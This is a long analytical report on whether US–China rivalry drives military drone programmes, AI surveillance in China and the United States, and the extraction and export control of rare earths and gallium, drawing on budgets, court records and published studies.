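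Governments also react late. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a reaction time to an extended version of the model and finds that, once the delay passes a critical length, a stable balance can give way to recurring cycles of arming. Delay also makes budget comparisons harder to interpret, because a weapon that China displays in one year may not affect American spending until two or three years later, when the change in spending has several other possible causes.

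### Paul Scharre's case against the label

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, thinks "arms race" is the wrong term. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. Countries may be racing to adopt it across their economies, and the largest gains in national power may come from civilian productivity. Most private investment in AI does not go into weapons.

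Scharre also argued that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race. He used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more countries at once, caused by their competition and not by domestic forces. Wallace considered growth of 4–5% a year after inflation normal, and said arms races involve growth above 10%. Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably meet Wallace's other conditions, since they have roughly comparable capabilities and each plans around the other. But Bloomberg Government had found only $5 billion of AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, about 0.7% of the total.

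In October 2025 Scharre repeated the argument in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He put AI's share of the budget at about 1%, again from Bloomberg's work, and said, "That's not even a priority." He thought the budget showed that the Joint Strike Fighter, a crewed jet, came first, although officials called AI their top priority. He prefers the term "adoption competition". Chinese laboratories may be six to twelve months behind American ones, but this matters little if the American military is five or ten years behind both.

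AI's small share of the budget is weaker evidence against an arms race than it looks, because Wallace's test is about how fast spending grows, and a share of 1% is compatible with very fast growth from almost nothing. Software is also cheap compared with ships, so a military could change how it fights without spending much on AI. Scharre calls the competition a security dilemma, which can leave both sides worse off even at ordinary levels of spending.

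### What the 2027 request changes

The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request would more than quadruple spending on drones and counter-drone weapons in one year. Most of the money would buy weapons or the means to use and defeat them, so the objection that AI is not a weapon is weaker here. If Congress had approved the request and China had done something similar, Scharre's argument from spending would be hard to maintain for robotic forces.

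But Congress has approved none of it, and Wallace's test applies to military spending as a whole. The Pentagon's budget was a little over $700 billion in 2020. Trump's request for $1.5 trillion in 2027 would mean average growth of about 11% a year before inflation, which would be abnormal by Wallace's standard. Much of that increase would come in the final year. The Senate appropriators' $1.1 trillion would mean growth of less than 7% a year before inflation, which is unremarkable once adjusted for inflation. The administration therefore wants a buildup on the scale of an arms race, but so far the country has not paid for one.

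In an arms race, China's military spending would have to be abnormal as well. Gentilucci (2021) compared military spending with economic output from 1989 to 2018 in *A causality analysis. Military expenditures and economic growth in USA and China*. China's military spending fell from 2.5% to 1.9% of GDP and stayed close to 2% for most of the period, while US military spending fell from 5.5% to 3.2% of GDP. In absolute terms, China's spending rose almost exactly in step with its economy (a correlation of 1.00, compared with 0.66 for the United States).

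This suggests that China gave its military a steady share of a fast-growing economy, and it counts against the idea that American purchases determined how much China spent. It does not directly test whether China was reacting to the United States, because the comparison left out American spending and any two quantities that rise every year will be strongly correlated. A steady share can also alarm a rival. When China's economy grew by around 10% a year, its military budget doubled about every seven years, and American planners had to consider the additional ships whatever share of the economy went to the military. Above all, the data end in 2018. *Military Expenditures and Economic Growth* (2026), a journal article that makes the same comparison, covers the same years, so neither work can show how China has paid for its newer robots.

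### Other reasons to buy robots

The war in Ukraine is the most plausible alternative cause, at least for the kind of robots both countries now want. Scharre told Rodriguez that Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats and used them to sink or damage several Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. The American plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with drones relies on the same difference in cost. The Pentagon announced Replicator in 2023, the year after Russia's full-scale invasion, which is consistent with this explanation. But the invasion doesn't explain the origin of China's programme, since Xi had already called for faster military intelligentization in 2017.

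The wars in the Middle East better explain spending on drone defence. Iran and its allies have used cheap attack drones, and defences against them would make sense even if China had no drones.

But a country can learn from a foreign war and also react to its rival. Suppose the war in Ukraine raises both countries' other motives in Richardson's model from 10 to 15. If neither reacts to the other, each adds 5 units. If both react as in the worked example, the rivalry doubles each country's increase to 10 units, because each also responds to what the other has added.

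Falling prices could work in a similar way. The research organisation RAND suggested in 2026 that large numbers of uncrewed weapons may become better value as they get cheaper and more capable. If the cost term in the example falls from 1 to 0.8, two countries that ignore each other increase their stocks from 10 to 12.5, while two that react to each other increase theirs from 20 to about 33. Cheap drones can therefore make an existing rivalry look much more intense even if neither government has become more hostile.

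Domestic interests are harder to assess. Smith cites Dieter Senghaas, who thought that domestic institutions, not the enemy, drove most weapons programmes. Drone companies in both countries benefit from larger orders. But the American armed services are attached to crewed ships and aircraft, and Scharre compares them to cavalry officers who were unenthusiastic about tanks. Left to themselves, the services would probably have bought fewer robots than Hegseth wants, so their interests explain the Pentagon's slow start better than its recent plans.

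Some of the buying is modernization. By Wallace's definition, a state that replaces old equipment with new technology is not in an arms race, even if it has a particular enemy in mind. SIIS, a foreign-policy institute in Shanghai, says many Chinese scholars think Asian countries raised military spending mainly for domestic reasons, including terrorism and long-neglected modernization, and that there was no "tit-for-tat" race. This may be partly right, but it is also a convenient view for China, because its neighbours worry about its army.

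### Smaller wars as testing grounds

In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) examine whether wars such as the one in Ukraine speed up military AI, and whether this makes a war between great powers more likely. They reviewed earlier research and historical cases, then rated each step on British intelligence's verbal probability scale. They judge the direction of an effect, not its size.

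They consider it "close to certain" that smaller wars speed the development and spread of military AI. Russian Lancet drones carry Nvidia modules that recognise targets in the last phase of flight, and Ukraine's Avengers software flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week in drone footage. Development cycles have shrunk from years to months. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange battlefield lessons. Militaries elsewhere have shifted spending to drones and drone defences.

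Kempkey and colleagues call it "genuinely open" whether the competition makes a great-power war more likely. New weapons that favour the attacker would give each side a reason to strike first, and earlier research found that arms races between established rivals are associated with a markedly higher probability of war. But in Ukraine, cheap drones have inflicted extremely heavy losses on massed attacks, and an advantage for the defender should make war less tempting. Kempkey and colleagues also take Scharre's objection seriously and leave open whether the competition is a real arms race or ordinary modernization.

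Chinese companies supply parts for Russian drones, and American weapons and intelligence have helped Ukraine. This makes it harder to treat the war in Ukraine as an independent explanation for the American and Chinese buildups. American officers who watch Russian drones are partly watching Chinese components at work, so what they learn from the war can also teach them about China.

### Who reacts to whom

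American officials say fairly openly that they are reacting to China. The Pentagon calls China its "pacing threat", meaning the challenge that guides its strategy and spending (Kavanagh 2026, *Costs of Militarized Rivalry with China*). Before 1914 Britain had a stricter rule that required its fleet to match the next two largest navies combined. The American rule has no numerical target, so officials can use it to justify almost any purchase. Replicator and Hellscape are more specific evidence of a reaction to China, since American planners designed them with China in mind.

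The evidence on China is weaker but points the same way, since many of the PLA's requests to companies are for tools to counter American strengths at sea and in space. Taiwan complicates the interpretation because China would want the island even if the United States had no drones, though the expectation of American intervention affects how large and advanced an invasion force China needs.

Each military appears to be reacting to the other, but mostly to its ships, submarines and satellites. Smith calls a contest between different kinds of weapon, such as castles and siege equipment, asymmetric. There is much less evidence that either country buys drones because the other has bought them. China's leaders want ways to counter uncrewed forces, but the war in Ukraine could have prompted this as easily as Replicator.

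Studies of nuclear weapons give some reason for caution about such links. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the best Cold War research found no tight action–reaction pattern between the superpowers, and that the United States is not the main driver of China's nuclear buildup. An Atlantic Council analysis finds that China's new nuclear systems do not look like a response to American ones. Drones may be different because a military can order and change them much faster than nuclear weapons. Kot (2025), in an Oxford thesis on the US–China AI rivalry, also argues that states compete harder when they cannot tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and these are harder to tell apart for AI than for missile silos.

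Each government prefers to blame the other for any arms race. In 2018 Michael Griffin, a senior Pentagon official, said of an AI arms race that "we're not yet in it". Two years later Will Roper, who ran Air Force acquisitions, warned of a "digital arms race with China". Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian warned about arms races in Asia, and Spencer-Churchill (2021), in *Embrace the Arms Race in Asia*, considers such warnings part of China's public diplomacy. Beijing has also accused American AI laboratories of "malicious competition".

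The order of events does not show that one side started the competition. The PLA has been interested in AI weapons since at least 2011, so its interest cannot have begun as a response to Replicator. But American forces had been using armed drones for about a decade by then. Governments also react to moves they only expect, so the first country to buy such weapons did not necessarily start the competition. Robert Work, for example, asked as deputy secretary of defense what the United States should do "if our competitors go to Terminators", meaning robots that decide faster than people, even if badly.

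Congress's decision on funding DAWG, the Pentagon's drone group, may soon provide a better test of whether this is an arms race. If Congress approves only a small part of the money requested, the PLA will have a reason to scale back its own plans for swarms and counter-drone weapons. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether the PLA does so, now that its procurement notices are offline.

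## Does the rivalry drive AI surveillance?

Militaries build drones to fight foreign forces, but police and immigration agencies use most surveillance systems on people in their own country. Even where the motive is domestic, the rivalry could affect how fast these systems spread, who supplies them and what the public will accept.

### How AI changes surveillance

Cameras, phones, licence-plate readers and electricity meters produce far more data than people can examine. *Tyranny of City Brain* (Liyanage, 2024) recounts that in 2017 two Chinese writers compared 50,000 cameras to 50,000 police officers who never sleep. But cameras only record, so without software an officer still has to watch the footage or search it afterwards. No police force has enough officers to do that for millions of cameras.

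Facial recognition reduces this work. The software turns a face into a list of numbers and looks for similar lists made from stored photographs. Even with a low error rate, most alarms can be false. Suppose a city's cameras scan a million faces a day, ten of them belong to wanted people, and the software wrongly matches one innocent face in a thousand. The police would get about 1,000 false alarms a day and at most ten correct matches.

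Once the software has identified someone, it can link the face to other records, such as those for the person's car, phone or relatives. This works best if every agency files its records under the same identity number. Linking can expose a false match, for instance if the person's phone was in another city at the time, but it can also copy one agency's mistake into other agencies' files.

Risk scoring then ranks people so that officers know whom to investigate first. The ranking may come from simple rules, such as flagging anyone who turns off their phone, or from a model trained on past cases. Human rights groups worry most about scores for things people have not yet done. HRIC (2026), a group that monitors human rights in China, describes profiles that estimate a person's "political risk" before they have taken any public action.

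Language models let surveillance software interpret the meaning of text and speech. Older software could search messages for a banned word, but people could avoid detection by using a different one. The New York Times' *China's Security State Sells an A.I. Dream* reports that an executive at the Chinese company iFlytek said its software could help police infer that a caller was describing a crime in a roundabout way, and that its speech model recognised 202 Chinese dialects. These are a vendor's claims, but the general ability is real, and it lets police examine calls, reports and posts that nobody previously had time to read.

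### The policing platform in Xinjiang

The best-documented Chinese system is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) in Xinjiang, a north-western region with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* examines the phone app that connects police officers to the platform. The organisation obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. The researchers could not log in or connect to the servers, so they learned what tasks the app gives officers but did not see the data the platform holds.

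Officers use the app to enter personal details, including a person's exact height and the colour of their car, which the platform links to the person's identity number. The platform also tracks phones, identity cards, vehicles, electricity use and visits to petrol stations. When it detects something it classes as abnormal, it alerts an officer, who must investigate. Using a phone registered to someone else or an unusually large amount of electricity can trigger an alert. The app flags 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks. It also tells officers to investigate the relatives of people with foreign links.

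The platform also generates lists of people for officials to consider detaining. Human Rights Watch cited credible estimates that the authorities were holding up to a million people in "political education" camps. The Intercept (2021) obtained a leaked police database from Ürümqi, the regional capital, and said the police reports in it confirm many elements of the internment campaign.

Many of the alerts that Human Rights Watch describes would need only simple rules, not advanced AI. The platform's power appears to come mainly from linked data on every resident and a police force large enough to act on the alerts.

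The motive for such systems is domestic, whether or not the government's explanation is accurate. The Chinese authorities say they need them to fight separatism, terrorism and extremism. Xinjiang has had serious violence, including the bombing of an Ürümqi market in 2014, and the government claimed in 2019 that it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there since 2014. But Human Rights Watch found that many, if not most, of the behaviours the platform watches for have no clear connection to terrorism.

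The timing also suggests that China's surveillance has domestic origins. China's police ministry began a nationwide data network, the Golden Shield Project, around 2000, and in 2003 it began adopting "intelligence-led policing", a model that British police had developed. The government stepped up surveillance in minority regions after protests by Tibetans in 2008 and riots in Ürümqi in 2009. *The world’s largest surveillance system is growing—and so is the backlash* (McGregor, 2020) reports that government orders for surveillance equipment and maintenance rose by nearly 1,900% from 2010 to 2019. Most of that decade came before AI was a major theme of US–China relations.

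### Language models in Chinese policing

Chinese police are modernising the country's surveillance network. In *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*, Olcott (2026) found local governments buying systems that track people, analyse behaviour and try to predict unrest. She drew on more than a dozen procurement documents and interviews with people who knew the contracts. The Decoder reports that the older network could identify particular people but sent its footage to central data centres for processing, and that local authorities are now adding computer vision and language models to millions of old cameras. The procurement documents are a small sample for a country of China's size, and buying a system does not show that its predictions are accurate.

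*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) found that the Chinese government uses AI in policing, courts and prisons. Courts are under pressure to let software recommend judgments and sentences as well as draft routine paperwork. The researchers work at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which advises Australia's government on defence, and the Human Rights Foundation paid for their report. Much of their evidence is harder to dismiss than opinion because it comes from Chinese procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements.

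The evidence on minority languages is especially useful for identifying motives. Commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan too poorly for effective monitoring, and companies have little reason to improve them because the market is small. The Chinese state is therefore supporting models for these languages, with the stated purpose of monitoring and controlling communication in them. Competition with American AI companies would not explain this choice of languages.

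AI works better in some parts of this system than in others. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for online censors and concluded that platforms still need people to make cultural and political judgements. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that censorship also limits the data available to its own software, because a model needs examples of dissent and people who fear punishment write less of it.

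### Unrest and police purchases

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Chinese police buy facial recognition in response to unrest. The economists collected records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of events extracted from news reports. They then searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition companies. They compared each prefecture with itself over time; a prefecture is an administrative area that usually includes a city and its surroundings.

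When a prefecture had roughly 18 more unrest events (one standard deviation), its police signed about 0.7 more contracts for facial recognition in the next quarter (about 0.2 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7 contracts a quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the police seem mostly to have been reacting to it.

Some other local change could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The economists therefore looked at only the unrest that weather could explain, because weather affects whether people take to the streets but should not otherwise affect what the police buy. This unrest had a larger effect on purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. However, that result depends on a random step in the calculation, and the median over 100 repetitions was 0.24, much closer to the simpler estimate.

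The purchases also appear to have reduced unrest. In prefectures where the police had bought one standard deviation more facial recognition, weather that usually encourages unrest had about a quarter less effect. Where they had also bought more high-resolution cameras, it had about half the effect. Cameras alone made no such difference, nor did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. This result is less certain than the one on purchases, because the estimate of a quarter passes only a loose test of statistical significance in two of its four main versions, and the prefectures where police bought more of the software were not chosen at random.

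Beraja and colleagues then found that within two years of a first police contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. They counted registered products and major upgrades, most of them small improvements. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. One likely reason is that police contracts give companies access to large amounts of data as well as money. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting, although from a low base, since the economists found only 176 export deals in total.

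The economists caution that AI is not the main reason for China's stability, nor is repression the main reason for its success in AI. They compared prefectures within the same quarter, which removes the effects of anything that touched all of China at once, including tension with the United States. They show that local unrest drives some police purchases, but they cannot show how much the rivalry added to purchases across the country.

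*AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), challenges the broader idea that AI simply strengthens authoritarian governments. It argues that the effects depend on existing institutions, civil society and how a government adopts the technology. This is a reason not to apply the Chinese results to every autocracy, but it does not undermine the estimates themselves, and no published re-analysis appears to do so.

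### Sales to other governments

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) finds that China exports substantially more surveillance AI than any other country, and that its lead is larger than in other advanced technologies. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to buy it, particularly after unrest at home.

The economists compared facial recognition with China's other high-technology exports to check whether China simply sells more of everything to autocracies and weak democracies. Facial recognition was the only technology for which China's exports leaned towards these governments, they wrote in the Taipei Times (2024). They found no similar pattern in American exports.

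Purchases also coincided with broader declines in the quality of the buyers' institutions. The economists are right to treat this cautiously. The software may not have caused the decline, because a government that is becoming more repressive may both weaken its courts and buy cameras.

Most of these buyers are not competing to lead in AI, yet they buy surveillance software after unrest, as Chinese prefectures do. Domestic politics alone can apparently create the demand. Rivalry may still affect supply. A Chinese company that already sells to hundreds of police departments at home can offer a tested product abroad, and the Chinese government gains influence from the sale.

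### American immigration enforcement

In the United States, the best-documented recent growth is in immigration enforcement. The Department of Homeland Security publishes an inventory of its uses of AI. The American Immigration Council, an advocacy group, counted 58 new uses related to immigration between July 2025 and January 2026, according to World Journal's *ICE利用AI追蹤移民 白卡、糧食券恐成線索*. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) accounted for 28 of them and Customs and Border Protection for 23. Half of the new systems used generative AI, which can summarise evidence and search case files. The count is a poor measure of scale, because a minor office tool and a national face search each count as one use.

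Immigration agents now use some of these tools on the street. With Mobile Fortify, an agent photographs a face with a smartphone and searches for it in several government databases. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) reports that agents used it during a large operation in Minnesota early in 2026. The city of Minneapolis estimates that the operation led to 4,000 arrests, a figure not limited to arrests that followed a scan. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that ICE also planned to offer a face-scanning app to potentially more than a thousand other agencies.

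Another tool, ELITE, made by the data company Palantir, maps possible targets and helps ICE decide where to act first. Federal agencies are also trying to combine tax, health-insurance, food-aid and voter records. Saira Hussain of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, cautioned that this does not mean ICE has already used everyone's benefit records for enforcement.

Connecting databases is the less visible work. Biometric Update's *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* describes STELLA, an ICE platform that gives staff access to language models. ICE uses 12 AI applications and wants software agents that can carry out multi-step tasks. In September it placed an order worth up to almost $4 million for software that lets its separate systems exchange data. The procurement records do not show that every investigative database feeds into STELLA.

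Contracts can also look more alarming than they are. ICE signed a three-year, nearly $1 million agreement for software that analyses conversations on more than 30 social networks. The vendor said the tools were for public communications and that using them to track individuals would violate their terms, according to Biometric Update's *ICE contract reveals AI social media monitoring capabilities, raises surveillance questions*. ICE describes the purchase mainly as support for its press work.

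Court records are better evidence of how agents behave. Four Maine residents have sued over files that ICE kept on people who watched or filmed arrests. One plaintiff filmed an arrest in January 2026, and within days an agent had entered her address, phone number and details about her partner in a Palantir case-management system. Agents labelled some observers "professional protester" or a threat to law enforcement, according to ynet's *האח הגדול של טראמפ*. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) explains that such records can reach the system that screens travellers at the border.

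The Department of Homeland Security calls the lawsuit baseless and denies that it runs a database of protesters. It says the agent created records only for people he considered a safety threat and put nobody on the terrorist watchlist. Even by the department's account, an officer's opinion of a bystander can enter a system built for criminal investigations. Unlike people in the US, residents of Xinjiang have no independent court in which to demand such records.

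None of these systems needs China as an explanation. They serve an immigration campaign that the Trump administration would very probably have pursued anyway.

### The lapse of Section 702

American surveillance is more likely to involve China when it gathers foreign intelligence. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. If an American emails one of these foreigners, the agencies obtain that message too, and officials can later search the collection for the American's name. The provision grew out of counter-terrorism. Congress passed it in 2008 to retroactively legalise a wiretapping programme from after the September 11 attacks, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026).

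Section 702 expired in June 2026, but collection has continued. Existing court orders allow it until 17 March 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. In April, the House had voted 235–191 to extend the law to 2029. Its bill would have required FBI lawyers, rather than supervisors, to approve searches for Americans' information. Reformers want these searches to require a warrant from a judge. In June, the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up the bill.

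The administration wants a renewal before Democrats take control of Congress in January. In late November Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said this could happen only as part of a larger bill. Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, doubted it could happen this year. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, though he feared internet companies might stop cooperating.

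Software has complicated the dispute over searches. FBI Director Kash Patel said that more than 99% of the bureau's searches followed the rules. But *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary from Homeland Security News Wire, describes an unpublished court ruling that reportedly criticised agencies for using filters to pull out Americans' messages without logging this as a search. Patel's figure would not include unlogged searches. A language model that summarises thousands of messages could raise the same problem, since an analyst might learn about an American without typing a name.

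Agencies can also buy information about Americans without a warrant from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal records. More than two dozen groups that oppose a quick renewal argue that AI has made it cheaper to analyse large amounts of such data, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*.

### What the rivalry adds

Espionage is the clearest reason rivalry might increase surveillance. Chinese officials and hackers abroad are obvious targets for American intelligence, so tension with China strengthens the case for keeping Section 702, although the law predates the AI rivalry by about a decade. In China, the Xinjiang app prompts officers to investigate people whose relatives have foreign links. In June 2026 a German journalist found an unsecured prototype of a police dashboard with profiles of foreign reporters, according to the news aggregator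 ThreatCluster. This is evidence that Chinese police distrust foreigners, but not that they single out Americans.

Competition for markets is a weaker explanation. China gains when its companies sell cameras and software abroad, and Ryan and colleagues found that China wants to use its minority-language monitoring in countries along the Belt and Road, the Chinese programme of foreign infrastructure projects. But this monitoring would target the Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority communities that the government already monitors at home, so it looks more like domestic control extended abroad than an attempt to outsell American companies.

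Domestic surveillance may do more to drive the rivalry than the reverse. Beraja and colleagues found that police contracts help Chinese companies build better commercial software, which would make China a stronger competitor in AI. American officials might then see Chinese technology as a greater threat, even though the Chinese police bought the software to deal with local protests.

Rivalry also affects which products the police choose. Chinese police are exploring models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for surveillance, data analysis and report writing, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. Chinese discussions present DeepSeek's success as a gain in "algorithmic sovereignty", or less dependence on foreign software. American export restrictions make this independence more valuable to China, but police could have wanted the same functions from an American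 product.

US companies "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state over 25 years, according to an Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2025). They sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police, government bodies and surveillance companies despite repeated warnings from Congress. Some of it helped the authorities track and grade Uyghurs in Xinjiang. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, found that data centres used for surveillance in the region still require compatibility with American technology.

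Much of China's surveillance system grew out of trade with the United States, at a time when American companies sold to Chinese police. This history is hard to reconcile with the claim that the rivalry created the system. If the rivalry cuts off such sales, it may even slow some Chinese surveillance, at least until domestic suppliers catch up.

### "Not like China" as a standard

Rivalry could also restrain surveillance in democracies. An American politician who condemns the cameras in Xinjiang may find it awkward to vote for something similar at home. Ryan and colleagues argue that democracies usually cause harm with AI through neglect, whereas the Chinese government deliberately builds repression into its systems. A democracy that wants to keep this distinction has a reason to accept court oversight, audits and limits on what its police may collect.

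China also restricts some surveillance. According to IEEE Spectrum's *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*, Chinese regulators published draft rules on facial recognition in 2023, after years of court battles over the technology. The final rules took effect in June 2025. They give Chinese citizens some protection from companies, which generally must obtain consent and offer another way of proving identity, but very little from the state, because the police keep wide freedom to use cameras for public security.

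There is little evidence that comparison with China restrains Washington. Ryan and colleagues report that the Trump administration has dropped civil-rights protections from federal AI policy and let agencies waive risk controls for the sake of innovation and competitiveness. Competition with China can thus be used to argue for fewer limits as easily as for more. The comparison also sets a low standard, since ICE could connect far more databases than it does now and still fall well short of what police have done in Xinjiang.

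Recent American resistance to surveillance has come mostly from domestic politics. Groups that oppose a quick renewal of Section 702 cite the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches, and past abuses against both left and right. Companies can object too, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon over domestic surveillance. Mother Jones reports that in the November elections, several cities voted to remove Flock's licence-plate cameras or to require public approval before installing them. Flock has about 120,000 cameras on American roads.

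## Does the rivalry drive the extraction of minerals and energy?

The drones and surveillance systems that both countries are buying need metals, electricity and water. China dominates the supply of several of these metals, and since 2023 it has restricted their export in its disputes with the United States. Washington has responded by paying for mines and factories outside China. The rivalry has clearly affected where companies refine metals. It is harder to show that the rivalry has made the world extract much more, because electric cars and power grids use far more of most of these materials than weapons and AI do.

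### From ore to motor

A drone's electric motor contains permanent magnets, which keep their magnetism without a power supply. The strongest common type consists mainly of iron, boron and two rare earths, neodymium and praseodymium. Manufacturers add small amounts of dysprosium and terbium, two scarcer rare earths, so the magnets keep working when the motor gets hot. Data centres use similar magnets in cooling fans and hard drives.

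Rare earths are fairly common in the ground, but they occur together and are so chemically similar that they are hard to separate. A refinery passes the dissolved metals through a long series of tanks, each of which separates them a little more. Other plants then turn the refined oxides into metal, alloy powder and finally magnets. China's share is largest in these later stages, according to the International Energy Agency's report *Rare earth elements*. Johnston (2026), in the US Geological Survey data sheet *Rare Earths*, estimates that China mined 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tonnes in 2025.

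| Stage | China's share of world output |
|---|---|
| Mining of all rare earths | 69% (2025) |
| Mining of the four magnet metals | 60% (2024) |
| Refining of the four magnet metals | 91% (2024) |
| Sintered magnets, the usual type in car motors | 94% (2024) |
| Primary gallium | 99% (2025) |

China's share of rare-earth refining has begun to fall. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* puts it at 85% in 2025, after new projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia.

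Gallium compounds go into radar and the parts that control power in data centres, and germanium goes into fibre optics and the lenses of heat-sensing cameras. Gallium is mostly a by-product of aluminium production. Schnebele (2026) reports in *Gallium* that the United States has produced no primary gallium since 1987 and that gallium chips have no effective substitute in many military uses. Yet American imports of the metal were worth only about $15 million in 2025. A supplier can therefore withhold gallium, lose little revenue and still cause serious trouble for a radar manufacturer.

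Data centres also need copper for wiring, a great deal of electricity, and water to cool their chips. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023. That is less than half of what the country's public water systems withdraw in a day. Shortages are therefore a local problem, most likely where a company builds in a dry area.

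China built this position before AI became a theme of its relations with the United States, so competition over AI cannot have been the original motive. Its share of sintered magnets was already about 50% in 2005. It introduced mining quotas in 2006 and later merged its producers into a few state-owned groups, which have benefited from cheap energy and land. The IEA attributes these policies partly to resource conservation and partly to a wish to earn more from China's minerals.

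### The controls of 2025 and the truce

China has used rare earths as leverage before. In 2010 it limited exports through quotas and licences, and some prices rose tenfold. It removed the limits after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

China's current series of export controls began in August 2023, when it started requiring licences for gallium and germanium. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) says observers widely saw the ban as retaliation for new American restrictions on chip technology.

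On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply in April and May. Some carmakers in the United States and Europe cut production or temporarily shut down assembly lines. Trade recovered after China issued more licences.

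The rules of 9 October 2025 extended China's export controls to five more rare earths and a range of refining equipment. One of the five was holmium, which magnet makers had begun to use in place of the metals restricted in April. Its inclusion suggests that Chinese officials were watching how foreign companies adapted. China also claimed the right to license goods made in other countries if they contained more than 0.1% Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese rare-earth technology. The United States had long applied similar rules to foreign products made with American chip technology.

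These rules came ten days after Washington extended its own export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. On 30 October he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, and each government agreed to suspend its newest measures for a year.

China's suspension of its new rare earth controls was due to end on 10 November 2026. On 9 November its Commerce Ministry extended the suspension until 10 January 2027 in a statement that gave no other details, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November the ministry also extended the pause in the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January. The next day Washington announced plans for new tariffs over excess manufacturing capacity, including 20% on Chinese goods.

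The truce has never covered all of China's export controls. Exporters still needed licences for the seven rare earths restricted in April 2025, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America that a separate ban on exports to American military users remains in effect.

Suspending a ban has not necessarily restored supply either. Hart and Funaiole (2026) examined Chinese and American customs data in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. China's exports of raw gallium fell by 94% in 2025 and had not recovered by the following spring. American records showed only one shipment from China after March 2025, of about 3 kilograms. In April 2026 the price outside China reached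 a record $1,850 a kilogram, while prices inside China stayed steady.

Hart and Funaiole suggest several explanations: a backlog of licence applications, concern about military uses, an attempt to favour Chinese chipmakers, or a wish to keep bargaining power. Customs data cannot show which is right. A backlog becomes a less plausible explanation the longer it lasts, and an account from AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers, points to military concerns. The company said it generally received permits for Asia and Europe but none for its American customers, whom China classed as "dual use".

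### What Washington has paid for

The clearest American reaction to the April controls came in July 2025, when the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which operates the Mountain Pass rare-earth mine in California. The purchase would make the Pentagon the company's largest shareholder. The Pentagon also guaranteed the company $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years, and it pays the difference if the market price is lower. At the average 2025 price of $69 in Johnston's data, the difference would be $41 a kilogram.

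A guarantee like this protects a refinery against falling prices, which a loan alone cannot do. Refineries outside China cost at least 20% more to build and about 50% more to run, on average, across the minerals the IEA studied. If a new American refinery opened and Chinese producers then lowered their prices, the refinery could go bankrupt, so lenders hesitate to finance one without a guaranteed price.

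The Pentagon also lent $150 million for a plant at Mountain Pass to separate heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium, according to Johnston's *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (2026). Another American agency approved a $465 million loan for a mine in Brazil. In total, the Trump administration has committed more than $7.3 billion in capital to rare earths and magnets, according to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*. The State Department has signed dozens of minerals agreements, with partners including Australia, Ukraine and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

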